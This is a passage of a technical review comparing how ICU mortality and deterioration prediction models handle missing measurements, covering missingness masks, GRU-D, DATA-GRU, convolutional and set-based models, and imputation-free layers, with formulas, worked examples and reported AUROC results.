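The pooled figures make every model look better than it is, because a model that gives each child the same list of diagnosis frequencies already scores 0.713. Averaging the AUROC over separate diagnoses restores the usual chance level of 0.5. On that measure the mask-only LSTM scored 0.783 and the best model 0.825, so much of the information the models could extract was in the timing of measurements.

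For a few diagnoses, the mask alone gave better predictions than the measurements. For end-stage kidney disease on dialysis, the LSTM scored 0.904 from the mask alone and 0.855 from forward-filled measurements. Only about 2.4% of the children had this diagnosis, or roughly 25 in the test set, so the difference may be noise. For scoliosis, which was much more common, adding the mask lowered the score from 0.914 to 0.897.

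The mask helped logistic regression less than it helped the LSTM because a linear model can use it only to learn a better constant to fill in for missing values. If the model adds 0.3 to a patient's score for each unit of lactate and 0.6 whenever lactate is missing, filling every missing lactate with 2.0 would have the same effect, since 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. A recurrent network can combine the mask with everything else in the record. Lipton and his co-authors give the example of a missing heart rate, which may mean that the patient went for a walk or had an emergency.

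A mask can help even if it only gives the model a better constant for patients with no measurement. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) analyzes linear regression with one incomplete variable. The best model ignores the mask for patients who have a measurement and predicts the average outcome of the unmeasured group for the rest. If the gaps carry no information about the outcome, the mask gets a weight of zero.

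The LSTM without a mask did slightly better when gaps were filled with zeros than with forward fill. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise values of exactly 0 as gaps. If so, withholding the mask does not reliably stop a flexible network from using the pattern of missing values.

But a gain from adding a mask doesn't prove that doctors' decisions carry information. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that masks generally improved predictions even when they had deleted values completely at random, so that the gaps were unrelated to the outcome. They then shuffled each row of the mask, which kept the number of gaps but not their positions. The shuffled mask made predictions worse for every model except XGBoost, which was unaffected. The true mask seems to help partly by marking which values were filled in. Models trained on the mask alone are better evidence that the gaps are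 informative.

### Predicting deterioration from how often nurses look

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for an outcome closer to death. It covers 63,285 eICU patients, 5.4% of whom died or had a cardiac arrest. A model given only the number of times nurses recorded each type of observation over 24 hours had an AUROC of 0.67. This equalled the AUROC of the modified early warning score, a standard bedside score based on vital signs and level of consciousness. A model with both kinds of input reached 0.71. Patients who deteriorated had an average of 37.5 heart rate recordings, against 24.7 for the others.

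The design probably exaggerates the contrast. The 24 hours of data ended 12 hours before death or cardiac arrest for one group and 12 hours before discharge for the other. Nurses have good reason to check a patient less often the day before discharge, but a model running in an ICU would not have the discharge date.

Hospitals have already used this signal at the bedside. The CONCERN early warning system produces hourly risk scores from how often and when nurses assess patients, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. Both rates are far below those of an ICU. The trial also tested the whole system, including its display and staff training, so it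 does not isolate the value of the measurement pattern.

Relying on what staff do is also risky. Lipton and his co-authors recall a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat less, it would remove the care that had lowered these patients' risk. Masks can have the same problem, and they also reflect local testing habits.

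### How GRU-D works

In the experiments above, the mask was another row of input. Che, Purushotham and colleagues, in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, instead changed the GRU so that the time since the last measurement controls how much an old value counts. They called this model GRU-D, with D for decay.

At each step t, GRU-D receives each variable's value x_t (if someone measured it), its mask m_t and its time gap δ_t. The gap is 0 at the first step. After that, if s_t is the clock time of step t, the gap is s_t − s_{t−1} when the variable was measured at the previous step and s_t − s_{t−1} + δ_{t−1} when it was not, so the gap keeps growing until a new result arrives.

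The network turns the gap into a decay factor between 0 and 1:

γ_t = exp(−max(0, w δ_t + b))

Each variable has its own w and b, which are trained with the rest of the network. The maximum keeps the exponent from becoming positive, so γ_t never exceeds 1.

The decay factor then blends the last measured value, x_last, with the variable's training average, x̄:

x̂_t = m_t x_t + (1 − m_t)(γ_t x_last + (1 − γ_t) x̄)

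When the mask is 1, this formula returns the measurement unchanged. When it is 0, the input starts near the last value and moves towards the average as the gap grows.

Take creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a patient's last result was 2.0, the average is 1.0, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. Six hours later the decay factor is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, and the network receives 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × 1.0 = 1.55.

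| Hours since the last test | Decay factor | Creatinine the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

Two familiar methods are limiting cases of GRU-D. If w and b are 0, the factor stays at 1 and GRU-D carries the last value forward. If w is very large, the factor drops to almost 0 at once and GRU-D fills the gap with the average.

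Che et al. justify the drift towards the average by homeostasis, the body's tendency to return to a stable state. This is a rough approximation, since the average ICU patient is not healthy and failing kidneys may not recover within a day. The network can learn a small w, which slows the drift, for a variable whose abnormal values persist, but the same w applies to every patient.

GRU-D also shrinks its memory. A second decay factor γ_h multiplies the previous hidden state:

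ĥ_{t−1} = γ_h ⊙ h_{t−1}, with γ_h = exp(−max(0, W_h δ_t + b_h))

Here W_h is a full matrix, so how much each element of the state shrinks depends on the gaps of all the variables. If the exponent for one element is −0.2, it is multiplied by 0.82, and a value of 0.80 becomes 0.65.

The rest is the ordinary GRU step, with x̂_t and ĥ_{t−1} replacing x_t and h_{t−1} and a mask term added to each sum. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1.

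r_t = σ(W_r x̂_t + U_r ĥ_{t−1} + V_r m_t + b_r)

z_t = σ(W_z x̂_t + U_z ĥ_{t−1} + V_z m_t + b_z)

h̃_t = tanh(W x̂_t + U(r_t ⊙ ĥ_{t−1}) + V m_t + b)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ ĥ_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

### What GRU-D achieved

Che and colleagues used the first 48 hours of data to predict death in hospital for 19,714 MIMIC-III admissions with 99 variables and 4,000 PhysioNet 2012 patients with 33. On average, 96% of a variable's values were missing in MIMIC-III and 82% in PhysioNet. The table shows the AUROC for GRU-D and some of the baselines, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation.

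| Model | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with mask | 0.772 | 0.763 |
| Support vector machine with mask | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| Random forest, forward fill | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| GRU, chained equations | 0.753 | 0.815 |
| GRU, average fill | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| GRU, forward fill | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| GRU with mask and time gap as extra inputs | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

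GRU-D beat the best baseline by about 0.015 on each dataset. On PhysioNet 2012, its standard deviation across the five rounds was 0.012, so its lead there is uncertain. The elaborate imputers mostly did no better than filling gaps with the average. The GRU-D paper attributes this to the imputers not being built for datasets with more than 80% of values missing. On MIMIC-III, GRU-D with 36 hours of data matched a random forest with 48 hours.

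They also ran a controlled test on recordings of hand gestures, removing values so that missingness was strongly related to the type of gesture in some versions and weakly related in others. When the relation was weak, the GRU with mask and time gap as extra inputs did badly, presumably because it had learned from irrelevant missing values. GRU-D had the highest AUROC at every strength of the relation. Even so, they warn that GRU-D may gain little, or fail, where missingness is uninformative.

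Researchers still build on GRU-D about ten years after these results. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) keeps its decay formulas and adds running summaries of the mask. For the example patient's lactate in hour 15, these summaries would be two tests so far, a missing rate of 87% and one test in the past six hours.

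GRU-D also scored near the top in a recent comparison. Park and Hong (2026), in *Missingness as Signal*, predicted death in hospital for 6,215 MIMIC-IV stays from ten variables. Their model converts each variable into an image of its fluctuations over time and adds a matching image of the mask. It had an AUROC of 0.723 and an AUPRC of 0.331, against 0.701 and 0.322 for GRU-D, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. These scores are lower than the 2018 ones partly because the models used only ten variables. PatchTST, a general time-series model given the mask as extra rows, nearly matched GRU-D's AUROC at 0.700 but had an AUPRC of only 0.269.

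Park and Hong also removed the mask from their model, which lowered the AUROC to 0.672. Blanking the parts of the image that came from filled values raised it to 0.710, and adding the separate mask image recovered the rest of the loss.

### Weighting values by their reliability

GRU-D reduces a measurement's influence as it ages. *DATA-GRU* (Tan, Ye and colleagues, 2020) instead weights each value by how much evidence supports it.

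DATA-GRU first fills the gaps with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a smooth curve through a patient's measurements and gives a variance for each point on it. The variance is small close to several measurements and large far from any. As in CDNet, each filled value gets an unreliability score u, here its variance, and measured values score 0. The network then computes a weight α and multiplies the value by it:

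α = σ(W_u(1 − u) + b_u)

x_weighted = α ⊙ x

Suppose that for one variable W_u is 4 and b_u is −2, and ignore the other variables. A measured value gets a weight of 0.88. A filled value with a variance of 0.3 gets 0.69, and one with a variance of 0.8 gets 0.23.

A parallel branch receives the measured values, with zeros everywhere else, so that it can learn from the pattern of testing. The network combines the two branches before an ordinary GRU step. It also shrinks the hidden state according to the time since the previous set of measurements, using the fixed formula 1/log(e + Δt), whereas GRU-D learns the rate.

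Tan and his co-authors go too far in criticising GRU-D for giving measured and imputed data equal weight, because GRU-D receives the mask and fades old values. If a variable has been rescaled to an average of 0, as in GRU-D's own experiments, GRU-D fills a gap with γ_t times the last value. Both models then shrink doubtful values towards the average, but GRU-D decides how far by the value's age and Tan's model by its variance.

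They tested the models on death in hospital, using five days of data from 34,660 MIMIC-III patients and one to six days from eICU.

| Model | MIMIC-III, 5 days | eICU, 1 day | eICU, 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU on values filled by the Gaussian process | 0.883 | 0.816 | 0.875 |
| GRU-D | 0.900 | 0.737 | 0.861 |
| DATA-GRU without the measured-only branch | 0.913 | 0.826 | 0.891 |
| DATA-GRU | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.896 |

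DATA-GRU had the highest AUROC throughout. But on eICU, GRU-D did worse than a plain GRU given well-imputed values at all six lengths of data, and with one day of data it was no better than logistic regression. So GRU-D's lead over imputation in its original tests did not hold on every database. The MIMIC-III scores may be too high, because the listed selection rules do not exclude patients who died during the five days of observation.

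### Which outcomes and patients benefit

Those papers each promote a new model, so their authors had an interest in showing that it won. Singh and colleagues, who had no new architecture to promote, compared the same kind of GRU with and without the mask on 48,336 records from the PhysioNet 2012 and 2019 cohorts. They always filled the gaps with 0 after rescaling. They trained on one part of each cohort and tested on the other part, which for the 2019 sepsis data came from a different hospital.

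| Task | AUROC without mask | AUROC with mask | Brier score without mask | Brier score with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | 0.737 | 0.814 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Sepsis at any time, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Sepsis, hour by hour | 0.766 | 0.757 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The gain for death, 0.012, was the smallest of the three, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.81–0.85 without the mask, 0.82–0.86 with it). Average precision, which is close to the AUPRC, rose from 0.493 to 0.511. The mask helped most with length of stay, which is plausible because staff preparing to discharge a patient have less reason to test her.

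The mask helped the sepsis model that uses the whole record, but it slightly lowered the AUROC of the hourly alarm. The whole record includes tests that doctors ordered once they suspected sepsis, so the mask can help the model recognise a diagnosis that someone has already made. An hourly alarm has to work before that point, and there the mask led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms. The move to a new hospital probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the whole-record model was tested at the same hospital and still benefited from the mask.

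The gain in predicting mortality also varied between groups of patients. AUROC rose by between 0.008 and 0.015 for patients over 55 and by 0.026 for those aged 35 to 45, but it fell by 0.005 and 0.007 for the age groups on either side of 35 to 45. Among unit types, the gain was largest for cardiac surgery patients, at 0.017, and there was no gain for coronary care patients.

The erratic pattern among younger patients looks like chance. The youngest group had 268 patients, and the intervals for its AUROC run from about 0.74 to 0.94. The gain among older patients is more credible because it appears in all three older age groups, which together make up most of the test set.

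In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) added masks to logistic regression and tree-based models that predicted deaths in MIMIC-III. Singh and colleagues report that the masks improved these predictions too, and that they mattered more from the second day in the ICU.

### Whether GRU-D is a form of imputation

GRU-D's supporters sometimes present it as an alternative to imputation. According to *Classification of postoperative surgical site infections from blood measurements with missing data* (2017), it makes imputing the input unnecessary. But *Probabilistic Learning of Multivariate Time Series with Temporal Irregularity* (2023) and Tan and his co-authors describe GRU-D's formula as imputing missing values with a weighted average.

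The formula supports the second description. Six hours after the creatinine test, the network receives a value of 1.55 that nobody measured. GRU-D is not imputation-free if that term means computing no estimates of unmeasured values.

GRU-D trains its substitutes for missing values only on the outcome, whereas BRITS trains its estimates against real measurements. GRU-D's substitutes are therefore not meant to be accurate, which fits Qian and colleagues' experiments, where it performed poorly against plain forward fill. On PhysioNet 2012, GRU-D learned a fast decay for body weight. Since a patient's weight does not drift to the average within a day, this decay makes sense only as an aid to prediction.

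The main reply to the objection is that the mask lets the network give less weight to the substitute. Suppose that, for one element of the hidden state, the terms in the update gate's sum other than the creatinine mask term add up to −1, and the creatinine mask has a weight of 2. With a measured creatinine, the gate is σ(1), or 0.73, and the new column largely replaces the old state. With a substitute, the gate is σ(−1), or 0.27, and the network mostly keeps the old state.

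The mask can discount a substituted creatinine value only indirectly, because it is added to each sum and cannot switch off the value. It can only change how much of the whole candidate state gets through, including the contribution of a heart rate measured in the same hour. DATA-GRU's weights act on individual values, but they do not remove the substitutes either.

The 2016 preprint of the GRU-D paper shows how much each decay contributes. The AUROC on MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2012, respectively, was 0.835 and 0.833 with only the input decay, 0.843 and 0.824 with only the hidden-state decay, and 0.853 and 0.842 with both. Every version still received a number for each empty cell, so these experiments cannot show how the network would perform without substituted values.

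GRUwE, a later relative of GRU-D from *Still Competitive* (2025), goes further in that direction. It also combines a GRU with exponential decay, but it stores no last values, averages or time gaps for each variable. It predicted the next observations of patients and other systems more accurately than GRU-D on every dataset in the comparison, though that task is not mortality prediction.

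## The case for leaving the gaps unfilled

GRU-D discounts old values but still fills every empty cell with a number, which some researchers see as the problem. They have tried either keeping the grid without estimating the missing values or giving the network only the measurements.

### How an estimate can mislead

Liu and colleagues argue that imputed values may distort the clinical meaning of a record and bias a classifier trained on it. Doctors examine patients selectively and stop measuring when a symptom disappears, so a gap can be a sign of recovery. Imputation replaces that gap with an estimate that looks like another test result.

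Forward fill distorts the example patient's record. Her doctor stopped testing after hour 15, but the filled row has 2.2 in each of the next nine hours, so it matches the row of a patient whom staff tested every hour without finding any improvement.

Filling in missing values with the average can bias predictions. Suppose the average measured lactate is 3.0. Of 100 patients with a measured 3.0, 20 die, and of 300 patients without a test, 12 die, so the true risks are 20% and 4%. With the gaps filled, all 400 patients have a lactate of 3.0, and a model that uses only this number predicts a risk of 32/400, or 8%, for each of them. That is less than half the true risk of the tested patients and twice that of the untested ones.

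Adding the mask restores both risks. Filling the gaps with a value that no laboratory reports also restores them if the model is flexible. The bias in this example therefore comes from losing the pattern of testing, and careful imputation can keep that pattern.

Agarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2023) also argue in *No Imputation Needed* that imputation assumes some mechanism behind the gaps, which may introduce bias. Horn, Moor and colleagues (2019) point out in *Set Functions for Time Series* that a good imputer has to learn how each variable changes over time, which is harder than classifying patients and may not be necessary for it. Neog, Daw and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach* that a model may treat patterns created by the imputer as real trends.

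Neog and colleagues also found that, on weather data with 60% to 90% of values deleted, larger imputation errors generally went with larger forecasting errors. But forecasting a variable depends directly on its past values, whereas predicting death may not. In Le Morvan and Varoquaux's tests, much better imputation improved predictions only slightly.

Imputation also takes computing time. In one experiment by Neog and colleagues, on brain recordings with 80% of the values deleted, filling the gaps with SAITS took 949 seconds and training the classifier took another 398. Their model, which needs no imputation, trained in 347 seconds.

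### One short filter for each variable

Liu and colleagues' alternative, in *Integrated Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Health Risk Prediction*, keeps the hourly grid. For a 24-hour record, it works as follows:

1. Put 0 in every empty cell.
2. Add a column of zeros before the first hour and another after the last. The grid now has 26 columns, so a filter three columns wide can be centred on each of the 24 hours.
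3. Slide one filter along each variable's row, one hour at a time. Each filter has three weights and a constant, and all patients share the same filters.
4. Pass the resulting grid, which has the same shape as the original, through a GRU.
5. Convert the GRU's last hidden state into probabilities of death and survival.

For variable n at hour t, step 3 computes

z_t = max(0, w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_t + w₃x_{t+1} + b)

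The convolution's filters are very small, with only 80 learned parameters in total for 20 variables. No filter combines two variables, so the GRU is the first part of the model that can relate a rising heart rate to a high lactate.

Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the cross-entropy, which for one patient is

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the predicted risk of death. If the model predicts 20%, the loss is 1.61 for a patient who dies and 0.22 for one who survives. Liu and colleagues also give deaths extra weight in this loss.

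### Why a zero is still a filled value

In their example, Liu and colleagues multiply the readings 58, missing and 55 by the weights 2, 1 and −1 and add the products to get 61, using 0 for the missing reading. They do not count this 0 as imputed data, but a pipeline that imputed 0 would do the same calculation. The network processes a placeholder 0 in the same way as a measured 0.

The meaning of a 0 depends on the scale of the data. On the original scale, a living patient can't have a heart rate of 0, so a 0 clearly marks a missing reading. The filter then obscures this, because the fully measured sequence 58, 56, 111 also gives 61, and the GRU receives the same number for a missing reading as for a sudden jump.

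Most pipelines standardise each variable first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a 0 in an empty cell amounts to average imputation. Suppose the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10. The sequence 58, missing, 55 becomes −0.2, 0, −0.5, and the filter gives

−0.2 × 2 + 0 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.1

Filling the gap with the average, 60, on the original scale gives 58 × 2 + 60 − 55 = 121. Subtracting 120, the filter's output for three average readings, and dividing by 10 gives 0.1 again. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they standardised their data. If they did, their network starts from essentially the same grid as their baseline, which fills gaps with averages.

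The network can still learn from the gaps. When three neighbouring cells are empty, the filter returns its constant b, or 0 if b is negative. A long gap therefore produces a run of identical outputs, which the GRU can learn to associate with a lack of testing. Lipton and colleagues suspected that their LSTM used zeros in this way.

A convolution can use only the measured cells and scale up the result to make up for the missing ones. With two of three cells measured, the factor is 3/2, so the result in the example is 61 × 3/2 = 91.5. A moving average, whose weights are all 1/3, shows why the scaling is needed. With a 0 in the gap, readings of 58 and 55 average to 37.7, far below both. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 56.5, their true average.

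Scaling works less well with other weights. If the missing hour had a measured value of 56, the filter would have given 117. The scaled output of 91.5 is closer to this than the unscaled 61, but still well short. The unscaled filter would also give 91.5 if the gap were filled with 30.5, since 116 + 30.5 − 55 = 91.5. In this sense, scaling still implies a fill value, which depends on the neighbouring readings and the weights. When all three cells are empty, the scaling factor would be 3/0, so the designer needs a separate rule. Liu and colleagues' formula has no scaling factor.

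### What the convolutional model achieved

Liu and colleagues predicted death from the first 24, 36 or 48 hours of data in MIMIC-III and eICU. They label the outcome in-hospital mortality but also describe it as ICU mortality, which is narrower. The table gives their results using the first 24 hours. The InterpNet network interpolates each variable at regularly spaced times and then makes a prediction.

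| Method | MIMIC-III AUROC | MIMIC-III AUPRC | eICU AUROC | eICU AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fill, then GRU | 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.700 | 0.271 |
| Fill from similar records, then GRU | 0.712 | 0.250 | 0.690 | 0.262 |
| GRU with mask and time gap | 0.682 | 0.232 | 0.695 | 0.267 |
| GRU-D | 0.732 | 0.282 | 0.699 | 0.266 |
| BRITS | 0.746 | 0.288 | 0.711 | 0.257 |
| InterpNet | 0.658 | 0.211 | 0.727 | 0.331 |
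| Convolution without the GRU | 0.744 | 0.316 | 0.726 | 0.273 |
| Convolution and GRU | 0.805 | 0.383 | 0.755 | 0.341 |

The full model scored highest on both databases. On MIMIC-III, its AUROC was 0.059 higher than that of BRITS, the best baseline, and their standard deviations across ten training runs were 0.006 and 0.010. On eICU, its AUROC was 0.029 higher than InterpNet's, but its AUPRC was only 0.010 higher, a difference no larger than the spread across runs.

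The experiments cannot confirm that the method did better because it left out imputed values, although Liu and colleagues suggest that bias in those values held back the other methods. The convolution without the GRU scored 0.744 on MIMIC-III, slightly below BRITS, so the lead in AUROC depended on combining the convolution with the GRU, which none of the baselines did. A fair test, which Liu and colleagues did not run, would keep the network fixed and change only what goes into the empty cells, for example by giving the same convolution and GRU a forward-filled grid.

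If the data were standardised, the paper's results suggest a different explanation, that the convolution accounts for the whole gain. Average fill followed by a GRU scored 0.678, and adding a convolution before the GRU raised the score to 0.805 on the same grid.

CDNet, by the same lead author, provides the closest thing to a comparison with a strong imputing model. With 48 hours of MIMIC-III data, CDNet had an AUROC of 0.767 and the convolutional model 0.805. The two papers report the same scores to three decimals for average fill, GRU-D and BRITS, so the cohorts were probably the same. But the two models also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of imputation either.

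The baselines may also have been weak. GRU-D scored 0.853 on MIMIC-III in its original paper, with 48 hours of data, but 0.729 here. Different patients and variables could explain part of the gap. A GRU given the mask and time gap did no better than average fill, although the same addition had helped in the GRU-D experiments. Oddly, the full model's AUROC on MIMIC-III stayed at about 0.805 whether it received 24, 36 or 48 hours of data, although a second day should add information. On eICU, it rose from 0.755 to 0.788.

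Liu and colleagues split each database at random, using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The test patients therefore came from the same hospitals as the training patients. eICU covers 208 hospitals, so they could have kept some out of training and tested the model on those, but they did not. They also did not train the model on one database and test it on the other, or measure calibration.

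### Records without empty cells

A patient record has empty cells only when it is laid out as a grid of times and variables. Shukla and Marlin's 2020 survey describes another form, a set of triples of time, variable and value, which has no cells to fill. In the same year, Sun, Hong and colleagues found that neither filling the grid nor modelling the raw measurements outperformed the other.

Triples also keep detail that the grid discards. If a patient's heart rate is 96 at 02:10 and 131 at 02:50, an hourly grid that stores the median contains 113.5, a value nobody measured. The triples keep both readings and their times.

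SeFT, the model from *Set Functions for Time Series*, takes such a set as its input. A small network h converts each triple into a list of numbers, without reference to the other triples. SeFT averages these lists, and a second network g turns the average into a prediction:

f(S) = g((1/|S|) Σ h(s))

Here S is the patient's set of triples and |S| is the number of triples. The order of the triples does not matter, but their times do, because SeFT encodes each time as several sine and cosine values and passes them to h.

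The example patient's record has 26 triples, two of them for lactate. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose h returns one number per triple. All the numbers below are invented except 1/26.

| Triple | Output of h | Weight in a plain average | Weight with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, lactate, 4.1) | 2.0 | 1/26 = 0.038 | 0.446 |
| (15, lactate, 2.2) | 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| (9, heart rate, 100) | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
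| 23 other heart rates | 0.3 on average | 0.038 each | 0.022 each |

The plain average is 9.8/26 = 0.38. The high lactate is the most alarming result in the record, but it contributes only 0.08 of the 0.38 because it is averaged with 25 other triples. If a monitor recorded the heart rate every minute, the lactate's contribution would be close to zero.

SeFT therefore uses a weighted average. An attention layer gives each triple a score, based on the triple itself and a summary of the whole set. A softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. If the high lactate has a score of 3 and the other 25 triples each have a score of 0, the lactate's weight is e³/(e³ + 25) = 0.446. The weighted average is then 1.06, of which the lactate contributes 0.89. SeFT uses several sets of weights at once, so each can pick out a different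 aspect of the record.

SeFT does not use a mask, but the network still receives information about testing. If h returns 1 for every lactate triple and 0 for every other triple, the plain average is the share of measurements that are lactate tests. That share is 2/26, or 8%, for this patient, and 10/34, or 29%, for a patient with ten lactate tests and 24 heart rates. The average does not preserve the number of tests, since four lactate tests among 52 measurements also give 8%. A sum would preserve it, and Horn and colleagues tried sums and maximums as alternatives to the mean. The network also receives the time of each test directly, as part of the triple.

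To show the network using this information, Horn and colleagues plotted its attention weights for one patient's blood pressure. In the continuously monitored channel, the largest weights followed a sudden rise. In the channels that staff measured by hand, the weights were also high where measurements were close together, which Horn and colleagues link to the clinicians' concern. This was only one patient, but it suggests that a model can still detect gaps that are left unfilled.

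Treating the record as a set of measurements also suits an alarm that runs throughout the stay, because SeFT can keep running totals for its weighted average and add each new result as it arrives. In a test on hourly sepsis prediction, Horn and colleagues checked whether models were using measurements from later hours. When they removed the later data from the input, the AUROC of interpolation-prediction networks (which Liu and colleagues call InterpNet) fell from 0.941 to 0.742, while SeFT's stayed at 0.768. Interpolation was not the only source of leakage. A transformer's AUROC also fell, from 0.973 to 0.658, perhaps because one of its normalisation layers used statistics from the whole stay.

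### Attention over measurement times

mTAND, the model that Shukla and Marlin (2021), in *Multi-Time Attention Networks for Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, introduced, keeps a separate list of measurements for each variable. The network then computes values at a fixed set of reference times, such as every hour. At reference time t, the value for one variable is a weighted average of its measurements x_i:

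x̂(t) = Σ κ(t, t_i) x_i

mTAND computes the weight κ by comparing t with the measurement time t_i. It first converts each time into a list of numbers, one a linear function of time and the rest sine waves with learned frequencies. It then scores the similarity between the two lists and applies a softmax over the variable's measurements. If the weights at hour 9 are 0.6 for the example patient's first lactate test and 0.4 for her second, the result is 0.6 × 4.1 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.34.

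This number looks much like an imputed lactate. mTAND computes several versions of it with different weights and mixes them with the other variables before a GRU processes the result, so no single version has to be a good estimate. But Shukla and Marlin call the model interpolation-based, and the full version also learns to reconstruct the patient's measurements during training, as BRITS does. Although mTAND needs no separate imputation step, it is not strictly imputation-free.

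Its formulas also keep less information about testing than SeFT's. Because the weights for each variable add up to 1, a patient with one lactate result of 2.0 and a patient with ten such results both have a value of 2.0 at every reference time. If a variable has only one measurement, its weight is 1 everywhere, so the time of the test is lost. When a variable has several different results, their times do affect the weights. A related model in *Adaptive Time Encoding for Irregular Multivariate Time-Series Classification* learns where to place its reference points so that they capture patterns of missing values.

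### Transformers and switches

STraTS, which Tipirneni and Reddy presented in *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series* (2022), also represents the record as triples. They object to imputation because it adds noise and computation, and to aggregation because it suppresses fine detail. STraTS is a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate the items in its input to one another. Its training is partly self-supervised, using tasks built from the records themselves, such as predicting hidden or later values, so it can also learn from patients whose outcome is unknown.

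A standard transformer needs more computation than SeFT, which processes each triple once. The transformer compares each triple with every triple, including itself, which makes 676 comparisons for 26 triples and a million for a record of 1,000. STraTS and SeFT both receive the time and variable of each measurement, so both have access to testing frequency.

*No Imputation Needed* describes SLAN, a model that uses a group of LSTMs instead of triples, with switches that adapt the network to the variables staff have measured. In the fourth hour of the example patient's stay, when only her heart rate is available, the lactate part of the network would have nothing to process. SLAN also uses the irregular timing of the measurements when it summarises each variable, so it too receives information about the gaps.

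### A layer that skips missing cells

Most of these models need their own architecture. Neog and colleagues designed MissTSM, a layer meant to let any time-series model accept gaps (final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026). It goes in front of an existing model and replaces the imputation step.

MissTSM keeps the grid but treats every cell as a separate item. It converts each measured value into a list of numbers and adds codes for the hour and the variable. Empty cells receive a dummy list, which the next step ignores. For each hour, the layer then computes attention weights over the variables:

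weights = softmax(q·k/√d + η m)

Here q is a learned query that is the same for every hour, k is the list for one cell after a learned transformation, and d is the length of k. The mask m is 1 for a missing cell, the reverse of the convention used so far, and η is a very large negative number, so a missing cell's weight is 0. The layer takes the weighted average of the measured cells, converts it into a row as wide as the original, and passes that row to the main model.

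In hour 3 the example patient has a heart rate and a lactate result. If their scores are 0.5 and 1.3, their weights are 0.31 and 0.69. In hour 4 only her heart rate is available, and its weight is 1 whatever its score. The formula is undefined for an hour with no measurements, because every weight becomes 0/0, so such hours need a special rule.

MissTSM does not estimate the missing lactate, so it is imputation-free in a stricter sense than Liu and colleagues' zeros or mTAND's averages. The main model can still learn to detect which tests took place, because the code for lactate contributes to the result for hour 3 but not for hour 4. The number of measurements in an hour is not a direct input, because the weights always add up to 1.

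Neog and colleagues came closer than Liu and colleagues to isolating the effect of imputation. They trained the same transformer with MissTSM and with gaps filled by SAITS or spline curves, on recordings of muscle activity, brain activity and gestures. MissTSM was comparable to or better than the filled versions on all three. However, they had deleted the values at random, so the gaps carried none of the information that gaps in clinical records do.

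Filling gaps worked better than MissTSM in some settings. On one set of electricity data with 60% of values deleted, a forecasting model had a mean squared error of 0.176 with spline-filled gaps and 0.205 with MissTSM at the shortest forecasting horizon. At the longest horizon, the errors were 0.385 and 1.080. Neog and colleagues conclude that simple imputation is adequate when few values are missing or the data follow a regular cycle, but intensive care laboratory tests meet neither condition.

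### Mortality results

The table shows the AUROC of three designs for predicting death from 48 hours of data, along with the score each paper reports for GRU-D.

| Design | Database | AUROC | GRU-D in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeFT (2019) | MIMIC-III | 0.839 | 0.857 |
| SeFT (2019) | PhysioNet 2012 | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| mTAND (2021) | MIMIC-III | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| mTAND (2021) | PhysioNet 2012 | 0.858 | 0.818 |
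| Liu and colleagues (2022) | MIMIC-III | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| Liu and colleagues (2022) | eICU | 0.788 | 0.719 |

SeFT did worse than GRU-D on both databases in its own authors' experiments. The difference was larger in AUPRC on MIMIC-III, where SeFT scored 0.463 and GRU-D scored 0.520. SeFT's main advantage was speed. It took 14.5 seconds to pass through the MIMIC-III training data, while GRU-D took 133 seconds.

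mTAND did better than GRU-D on both databases. On MIMIC-III it was level with ODE-RNN, a recurrent network whose hidden state changes continuously between measurements, which scored 0.856. But a pass through the training data took mTAND 0.2 minutes and ODE-RNN 16.5. Shukla and Marlin also tested SeFT on MIMIC-III, where it scored 0.849 and beat GRU-D, the reverse of the order that Horn and colleagues found.

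These reversals are a reason to be cautious about any single comparison. GRU-D's AUROC on MIMIC-III ranges from 0.729 to 0.857 in the table, and that spread is larger than any design's lead over GRU-D. The cohorts differ. Shukla and Marlin's version has 12 variables and an 8.1% death rate, while Horn and colleagues' has a death rate of about 10%. Differences in how well each group tuned its baselines probably contribute to the spread too.

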